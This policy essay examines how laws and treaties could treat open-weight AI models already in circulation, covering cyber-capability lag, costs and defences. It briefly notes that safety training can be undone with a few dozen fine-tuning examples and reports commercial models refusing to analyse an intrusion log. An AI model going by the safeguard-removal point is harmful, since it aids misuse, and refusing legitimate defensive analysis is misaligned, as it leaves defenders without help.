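Most of the duties involve information. A provider has to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of what it trained the model on. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip most of the documentation, unless the model poses what the act calls "systemic risk". The act presumes that risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, even if the models are open-source.

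The developer of an open-weight model from 2024 has some paperwork to finish by 2027 and may have to assess the model's risks, but this does not change the copies already downloaded. The Commission's guidelines allow for a provider being unable to retrain an old model or recover every record of its training data, as long as it explains why. Someone with a copy on a laptop has no duties under the legacy clause, although a company that builds the model into a product may have duties as the maker of that product.

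In a serious case the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The act defines recalling an AI system as getting it back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer can recall a hosted model, but with open weights it can only take down its own download page, which the act's definitions would class as withdrawal.

Under the guidelines, people who modify a model also become providers if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, so nearly everyone who adapts an old model takes on none of a provider's duties. This sensibly spares small developers, but it also means that someone could remove an old model's safeguards with a little training, and no one would be responsible for the result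 as its provider.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, published a far more drastic proposal in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a complete draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep them in a facility that inspectors monitor. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

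MIRI wants to stop further advances while leaving people with the AI applications they already have. But its draft limits improvements to existing models by banning additional training of more than 10²³ operations. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that limit is one hundredth of the threshold at which the European guidelines would start to treat whoever modifies it as a provider.

The training ban would give people a strong reason to keep models published before the treaty. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it published in July 2024. That is 38 times what the treaty would allow for a new model. People normally abandon an old model when a better one appears, but under this treaty nobody could lawfully train a better one by the same methods. The older models would therefore stay among the strongest that most people could obtain, possibly for decades.

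A limit on training also does not by itself restrict models that companies trained earlier and kept private, some of which are stronger than any public model. A treaty of this type would need a separate rule against publishing them. That rule would be among the easier ones to enforce because only a handful of companies hold the weights.

MIRI's scheme relies mainly on finding chips, which is much more practical than finding files because few factories make advanced chips, and large numbers of them need buildings and a great deal of electricity. Chip limits would also restrain the use of old models to some extent, although somebody with fewer than 16 H100s could still run many of them unobserved. MIRI concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. For now, the draft is more useful for showing that even people who want to halt AI development would focus their treaty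 on new training and leave most existing models in use.

### What a ban on possession would require

A government could go further and make it a crime to hold certain weights. The closest precedent is a bill the British government introduced in February 2025, which would make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess an AI tool made or adapted to generate images of child sexual abuse. The offence covers only tools designed for that purpose, so it would apply to a specialised derivative but not to the general image model it was built from. These tools have almost no lawful users, and police who find one will often find evidence of other crimes.

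A ban on a general-purpose language model would apply to many companies, universities and hobbyists who use it for ordinary work, and no one could tell from the file what its owner intended to do with it.

A law against keeping published weights would first need a list of the models it covers. Officials could identify exact copies by their file hashes, but they could detect derivatives only if they already had access to the suspect's drive. They would also find people who didn't know they were breaking the law, because many models have no record of which model they were derived from.

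Finding private copies would be harder still. Suppose a country has 10 million computers with room for the file, and 1,000 of them hold it. Police searching computers at random would find an average of one copy per 10,000 searched, and would have to search 5 million to find half of the copies. No democratic government would attempt this, and most constitutions would forbid it. If a known download site kept records and handed them over, police could concentrate on the people who had downloaded the model there, but the records would not include anyone who had received a copy from a friend.

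Suspects could also encrypt the file. The police would then need the legal power to demand passwords, which some countries grant and others reject. Network monitoring would not help much, because a 500-gigabyte transfer looks much like a backup of a video collection.

A treaty requiring the destruction of published weights would have to work across borders. A member that wanted a challenge inspection, like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would usually have no site to name. Each government would also have to trust that the others had not kept a copy for their own intelligence services. A government could keep a copy on a disconnected drive in a safe, with no outward sign that it existed, and deny having it at almost no risk.

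Such a ban would still have some effect. Banks, universities and cloud companies would delete listed models, since employees might report them and auditors could check. Cloud companies could compare customers' unencrypted files with the list. People would be more hesitant to share a banned model openly, and prosecutors could add a charge against criminals caught for something else. But the ban would work best on the holders least likely to do harm. Criminals and foreign governments would keep their copies, and security researchers would lose a way to study what those copies could do.

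### The case for leaving old models alone

The main argument for exempting weights already published is that rules covering them would be hard to enforce, and the possession example suggests that this argument is strong. A law that most people can break without detection also does some harm, because officials have to choose whom to prosecute and can choose unfairly.

Another argument against requiring deletion is fairness to existing users, who obtained the weights lawfully, often because they needed a model that nobody could take away. Cheung and Wang describe this as a security benefit for the Chinese state, whose ministries, banks and armed forces can run an open model offline, on classified data, without depending on a foreign supplier. Users elsewhere have the same motive. American companies that lost access to Mythos in June 2026 had built their defences on a model to which a single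 letter could end their access. If a law made them delete their downloaded models as well, those models would no longer provide the security they were chosen for.

Scientists also need old models to repeat published experiments. If a model used in a 2025 experiment is illegal in 2027, neither the researcher who published the experiment nor anyone who doubts the result can legally repeat it. A law could let laboratories keep copies, as the mine treaty lets armies keep mines for training, but someone would have to decide what counts as a laboratory.

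A senior engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that publishing today's largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has that power, already has better models. Z.AI publishes such models, so it has an interest in this argument. The argument also depends on today's computing costs, and hardware is getting cheaper. A model that only a large company can run now may be within reach of a small group in a few years.

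### Does a deadline cause a rush to publish?

The main argument against exempting weights already published is that it rewards whoever publishes most before the law takes effect. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and one holds its model back for six months of testing while the other publishes at once. If a law then restricts new releases, only the careful developer needs a licence. Announcing such a law therefore gives developers a reason to rush out weights that nobody can then recall.

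This has happened with physical goods. When Congress banned many semi-automatic assault weapons in 1994, it let people keep and resell those made before the law took effect. Roth and Koper, who evaluated the law for the US Justice Department, found that manufacturers had increased production in the months beforehand, and those weapons stayed legal.

There is no good evidence so far of a rush to publish AI models before a cut-off. Europe's cut-off of 2 August 2025 was public more than a year in advance. Moonshot AI and Z.AI published large models in the preceding month, but OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019 on 5 August, three days too late to get the extra two years to comply. OpenAI could easily have published them a few days sooner if the deadline had mattered to the company.

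The evidence that Chinese companies have hurried releases to get ahead of restrictions is only suggestive. Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, a day ahead of schedule and three weeks after Reuters reported that officials were discussing limits on advanced models. One day is too small a difference to show a motive, and companies hurry releases for many reasons. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their October releases just after the draft catalogue appeared, but they would have gained little from the timing, because later releases would also get licences almost automatically under the draft.

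A rush to publish weights before a legal deadline would be hard to detect because developers also have commercial reasons to publish. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, then returned to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8 while seeking a share of the revenue from other companies that run them. Webster thinks business strategy most likely explains the decision to keep Qwen 3.6 closed. If Alibaba had returned to publishing a month before a legal deadline, the change would have looked like a response to the law. Developers now publish so often that some large release will come shortly before almost any date a government picks.

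The absence of a rush to publish is also weak evidence of how developers would react to a stricter law, because they had little to gain from publishing early under any of these rules. The American rule exempted published models whatever their release date, so developers had no deadline to beat. The European rule gave models published early a two-year delay in duties that are fairly light for most open models. The Chinese draft would make a large difference only to technologies on its prohibited list, which companies could not export at all, and a company with a model trained on sensitive state data would have other reasons not to publish it. A law that banned open release of all frontier models from a fixed date would give developers a much stronger reason to publish early, but no major government has tried one.

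Lawmakers can reduce the temptation to publish before a cut-off date by choosing one that has already passed when they announce the rule, as the chemical weapons negotiators did for shells dumped at sea. A developer that published weights after the cut-off would lose its exemption and might face a penalty, but the public would still have the model. Only an interim ban on new releases, starting on the day of the announcement, would keep the weights private while the legislature debated. China's interim rule took effect on the day it was announced and covered exports already under way, but it only requires exporters to register.

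## What limits the harm from models that stay in circulation

The rules and drafts written so far leave published models with the people who already have them. This matters more because a file of weights does not degrade with time, whereas a CFC bank becomes less dangerous as it leaks. The file can still become less useful to an attacker if the people and systems they might target become better protected. But an attacker may also get more out of the same file later, through further training, better tools and cheaper computing.

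### Why people keep using old models

Old models lose customers quickly, even though their weights stay the same. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked the model versions sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. A typical leading model lost 96 per cent of its share of revenue in its first year, mostly to newer models from rival companies.

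The whole market grew about twelvefold over the same year, which makes that decay look faster than it was. Leading models that were still on sale after a year brought in only 8 to 39 per cent less revenue than before, depending on the definition of a leading model. Customers also stayed with old models for some kinds of work. A model's share of programming work halved in nine weeks and its share of role-play in seven months, while its share of translation did not decline.

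People seem to keep using an old model when it does the job well enough, and criminals probably do the same. The newest model offers little extra to a fraudster who wants convincing emails in twenty languages, but a lot to someone looking for flaws in well-protected software.

Developers typically stop serving a hosted model after about sixteen months, but they cannot withdraw copies that people have downloaded. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, suggests a partial remedy in which a developer takes down a harmful model and publishes a safer one so that people switch sooner. This should work on users who have no interest in the harmful feature, but anyone who wants it has a reason to keep the old file.

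### Getting more out of the same weights

The simplest way to get more from a model is to let it work longer. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured offensive cyber ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models managed tasks of roughly three hours with a limit of two million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

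A summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, reports that the result for one of those models, GPT-5.3 Codex, rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the researchers gave it ten million tokens for the tasks it had failed. Since 2024 the best models' results had doubled every 5.7 months, so the gain equalled about ten months of progress, though some of it probably came from having a second try. GPT-5.3 Codex is a hosted model, but the owner of a downloaded model can also set the token budget as high as they can afford.

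Further training can restore abilities that a developer tried to suppress. AISI reports that people can undo current protections of this kind in minutes, with a few dozen training examples. Tse and colleagues note that once one person has done this, others can download the altered version.

A developer can make it harder to train a model for harmful uses later by removing dangerous material from its original training data. In joint research with the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, AISI found that such filtering can resist later harmful training more than ten times as well as protections added after the original training. But a developer has to filter the data before training the model, so the method does nothing for weights already in circulation.

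### How far open models trail closed ones

The open-weight lag is the time it takes for a capability of the best closed models to appear in open-weight ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

To measure the lag, testers gave open and closed models the same tasks. For each new open model, they found an earlier closed model that had done about as well and counted the months between the two releases. One test had 70 short tasks, suited to people ranging from a technically minded beginner to someone with over ten years' experience, and each model got five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.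 DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test used simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than the headline range on this network, so the range fits the best open model better than it fits both models.

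AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the staff and alarms that a real attacker would have to avoid. But the testers did not tune their tools to the open models, so the results probably slightly understate what those models could do.

Other estimates are broadly similar. The summary of the Lyptus study gives a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an earlier Z.AI model. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows that the general performance gap between open and closed models reopened in 2025 after briefly closing.

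How much danger a lag in months implies depends on how fast the best models are improving. If the length of cyber task that models can handle doubles every 5.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as those the best open models can handle.

Progress is also uneven. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its July estimate cannot predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American government equivalent, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent leading models. This result does not show that the lag had grown, because with a six-month lag a July model should match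 closed models from January.

### If publication stopped today

If every developer stopped publishing weights on 5 December 2026 and the open-weight lag were six months, the best open models would match the best closed models of 5 June 2026.

| Closed models | Available from | Is the same cyber capability public? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes |
| Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Yes on short tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched them |
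| Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Yes, if the lag held through the April jump |
| Fable 5, Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | No, by four days |
| Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | By November 2026 | No |

The four-day figure is false precision. With a four-month lag, the capabilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would already be public as well. Even with a seven-month lag, those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would be public, so the April jump matters more than the exact lag. If open developers have needed longer than usual to reproduce that jump, a halt would keep much more from becoming public than the dates suggest. It would certainly cover the newest models, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch AI's capability index in November, according to its *Our latest work*.

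The halt would hold back only six months of progress on the first day, but eighteen months a year later if companies kept improving their hosted models. At the recent rate of doubling, the best hosted models could then handle cyber tasks about nine times as long as those the best public models could handle, up from about twice as long on the first day.

That calculation assumes that nobody steals or leaks a newer model and that the public models do not improve. In practice, users would keep training them and building better tools for them. The bigger token budget in the Lyptus study was worth more than those six months.

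### Who has the hardware to run them

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would need 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, or eighteen 80-gigabyte chips, plus room for the text the model is working on. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). At the 2025 price of Nvidia's H100, those would cost about $2 million, not counting the building, power supply or staff.

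OpenAI's open-weight models from 2025 are far smaller. The larger one fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, which cost roughly $30,000 at the same prices. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers and some laptops have.

The hardware required for K3 is out of reach for almost all individuals and most small organisations, including small criminal groups, but not for governments or large companies. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced attackers to account for most of the misuse risk from the largest open models.

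People who cannot buy the chips can rent them, or pay a company that already runs the model. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at their developers' advertised prices, against about $85 with the closed Opus models. Those prices would stop hardly anyone, but a hosting company can monitor its customers' accounts for abuse and close them. Hosting companies can therefore exercise some of the control that developers gave up by publishing the largest open models, because those models are too big for many people to run on their own chips.

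Smaller models weaken this limit. If the best open model for a consumer graphics card is at most a year behind the frontier, anyone with such a card can eventually run something as capable as today's largest models. But that would usually be a newer, more efficient model, and a halt to publication would cut off the supply of new models. People could still compress the large models that were already public or use them to train smaller ones, generally with some loss of ability.

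### How much cheaper an old model becomes

Roodman and Bye (2026), researchers at Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard AI test has fallen 13-fold a year. Their paper, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compares the cheapest models that reached each score at different dates. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

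The fall in cost came from replacing o3 with a newer model, so it doesn't show whether the cost of running o3 itself changed. The cost of reaching a given score also falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that score to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

Price records give a better idea of what happens to a single model. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The price of the same model fell about 7 per cent a year, while the price of a given level of capability fell about 40 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on OpenRouter, where the price of capability fell 71 per cent a year. The prices of models already on sale fell 14 per cent in a simple average and rose about 11 per cent when weighted by use. (Zhu's 40 per cent is much lower than a 13-fold fall, which is 92 per cent, largely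 because Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model at each score and Zhu covers the whole market.)

However, sellers do not have to pass on their savings, and someone running a downloaded model pays for chips and electricity rather than a seller's price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) separates the main causes of the decline. Among the most cost-effective open models, the cost of a given score on the PhD-level science test fell 4.6-fold a year. Better hardware cuts the cost of the same computation by 30 per cent a year, a 1.43-fold fall. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves a 3.2-fold annual fall, which the paper attributes to algorithmic progress, such as better training data and more efficient model designs.

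An old model gets the full benefit of better hardware. It gets little from algorithmic progress, most of which developers build into new models, though more efficient software for running models can help old ones too. For a job that costs $100 today, the differences add up quickly:

| What changes | Cost after one year | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, posted price falling 7 per cent a year | $93 | $80 |
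| Same model, hardware cost falling 30 per cent a year | $70 | $34 |
| Cheapest model that can do the job, cost falling 13-fold a year | $7.70 | 5 cents |

A 13-fold fall each year amounts to 3.7 halvings, and better hardware accounts for about half of one. The danger from a fixed stock of models would therefore grow much more slowly than the 13-fold figure suggests. If hardware costs fall by 30 per cent a year, the chips for Kimi K3 would still cost about $235,000 after six years. A well-funded gang could afford that, but most individuals could not.

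### Whom a restriction delays

Withholding a new model makes little difference to attackers who can already download one just as good, or who will soon get one some other way, but it may still deprive defenders. Commey analysed this problem mathematically, assuming a developer whose model is useful for both attack and defence. The developer chooses one of four policies: hosting the model under control, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publishing it at once with safeguards, or publishing it at once with almost none.

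The model has three groups of people: sophisticated attackers, ordinary defenders and opportunistic attackers. If the developer withholds the AI model, the first two groups look for a substitute. They might find one in a foreign release, and sophisticated attackers might steal one. Opportunistic attackers mostly wait for something free and easy to use.

Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time. The chance that a group still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt), where λ is its yearly rate of finding one. Commey's starting values for λ are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so after one year the attackers have a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute and the defenders 50 per cent. Publishing a model adds capability only for people who would otherwise lack it, so if the model is equally useful to both groups, publication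 adds more for the defenders.

The main result is that withholding model weights gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access over defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. Whether to publish also depends on casual misuse, the ordinary benefits of access and the fact that nobody can take the weights back, so this advantage alone does not make publication the better choice.

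With Commey's starting values, giving defenders a head start scores slightly better than publishing immediately with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, a head start in 31 per cent, controlled hosting in 18 per cent and nearly unrestricted publication in 7 per cent. These shares depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. With a wider range of values, publication with safeguards was best in 33 per cent of combinations and controlled hosting in 32 per cent.

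Casual misuse is the most obvious of several things that would overturn the case for publishing. Controlled hosting won in 2.5 per cent of the combinations with the least casual misuse, but in 38 per cent of those with the most. Publishing can also be the worse choice if the model helps attackers much more than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, so publication helps attackers more.

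A head start helps only if defenders have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With Commey's starting values, a six-month head start gives a representative defender about a 60 per cent chance of doing so. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, the chance is at most 11 per cent, however long the head start lasts.

Commey acknowledges that none of these rates comes from data. Nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders take to find a substitute, and the open-weight lag is a poor stand-in because it is based on release dates, which don't show who could use a model. Commey's model is most useful for showing what someone would have to measure before claiming that a restriction gains time. It also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or not, and that attackers and defenders find theirs independently. A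 major open release violates the second assumption because it gives both groups a substitute on the same day.

### Defences in place of withdrawal

Societies can also reduce the danger of public models by protecting whatever those models might help someone attack. Patching software, for example, can make a model less useful to attackers even though the model itself doesn't change. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws and a public model can find 40 of them. If the program's maintainers run the model first and fix those 40, an attacker using the same model finds nothing. But an attacker with a better model, one that can find the same 40 and 20 more, still has 20 flaws to exploit. Each update to the program may also add new flaws, so the maintainers have to keep checking.

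The open-weight lag gives defenders time to do this. AISI calls it a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. But finding a flaw isn't enough, because, as Commey notes, a patch protects people only after it has been tested, distributed and installed. An old router whose manufacturer has gone out of business may never get one.

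On 14 July 2026, the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to speed up part of this work. It is meant to check flaws that people find using AI, rank them by urgency and pass them to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Commey, the White House said in the announcement that the first stages had begun but gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

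Screening DNA orders can stop an attacker who has a dangerous sequence but still needs the physical DNA. However, a customer whom one supplier rejects can try a less careful one. A supplier that checks orders against a list of known threats may miss a new sequence, and laboratories that make their own DNA do not have to place an order.

When prevention fails, early detection and recovery can limit the damage. Hospitals and laboratories can watch for unusual infections, and companies can monitor their networks and keep backups that an intruder cannot reach. Open models can help with this too. After its break-in, Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but they refused to analyse a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, which included real attack commands. It then used its own copy of GLM-5.2.

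Bengio and colleagues found that evidence on how well such resilience measures work is sparse, partly because success is hard to observe. If a supplier refuses an order for dangerous DNA, nobody can tell whether the customer would have hurt anyone, and a company that suffers no break-in may have good defences or may just have been lucky. Governments are relying on measures whose effect they can't yet quantify, although patching and backups have a long record against human attackers.

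### Harms that move faster than the defence

The main objection to relying on defence is that it may come too late. If defenders need twelve months to protect people against a new capability, and open models acquire it after six, attackers have six months to use it. Defenders stay six months behind for as long as developers keep publishing models with new capabilities. If publication stopped, defenders would in principle catch up with everything public after six months, except for whatever people had since added to the old models.

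For some harms, defenders may never catch up. In 2020 drug companies developed Covid-19 vaccines faster than any earlier vaccine, but the first to complete large trials still reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. By then the virus had spread to nearly every country. A pathogen made with a model's help could spread just as fast, and the next one might need another vaccine. Recovery also has limits, because a company that restores its files from a backup still cannot make stolen medical records private again.

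Defenders can often use the same protection against many threats. Better ventilation and good masks reduce the spread of most airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified, and people can install ventilation and stockpile masks in advance. These measures would slow an outbreak and allow more time to develop a vaccine, but governments would have to pay for them before knowing whether they were needed.

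How urgent this is depends partly on what the public models can already do in biology. AISI tested only cyber capabilities and cautions against drawing conclusions about any others. A model that trails by six months in finding software flaws might trail by more or less in helping someone grow a virus.
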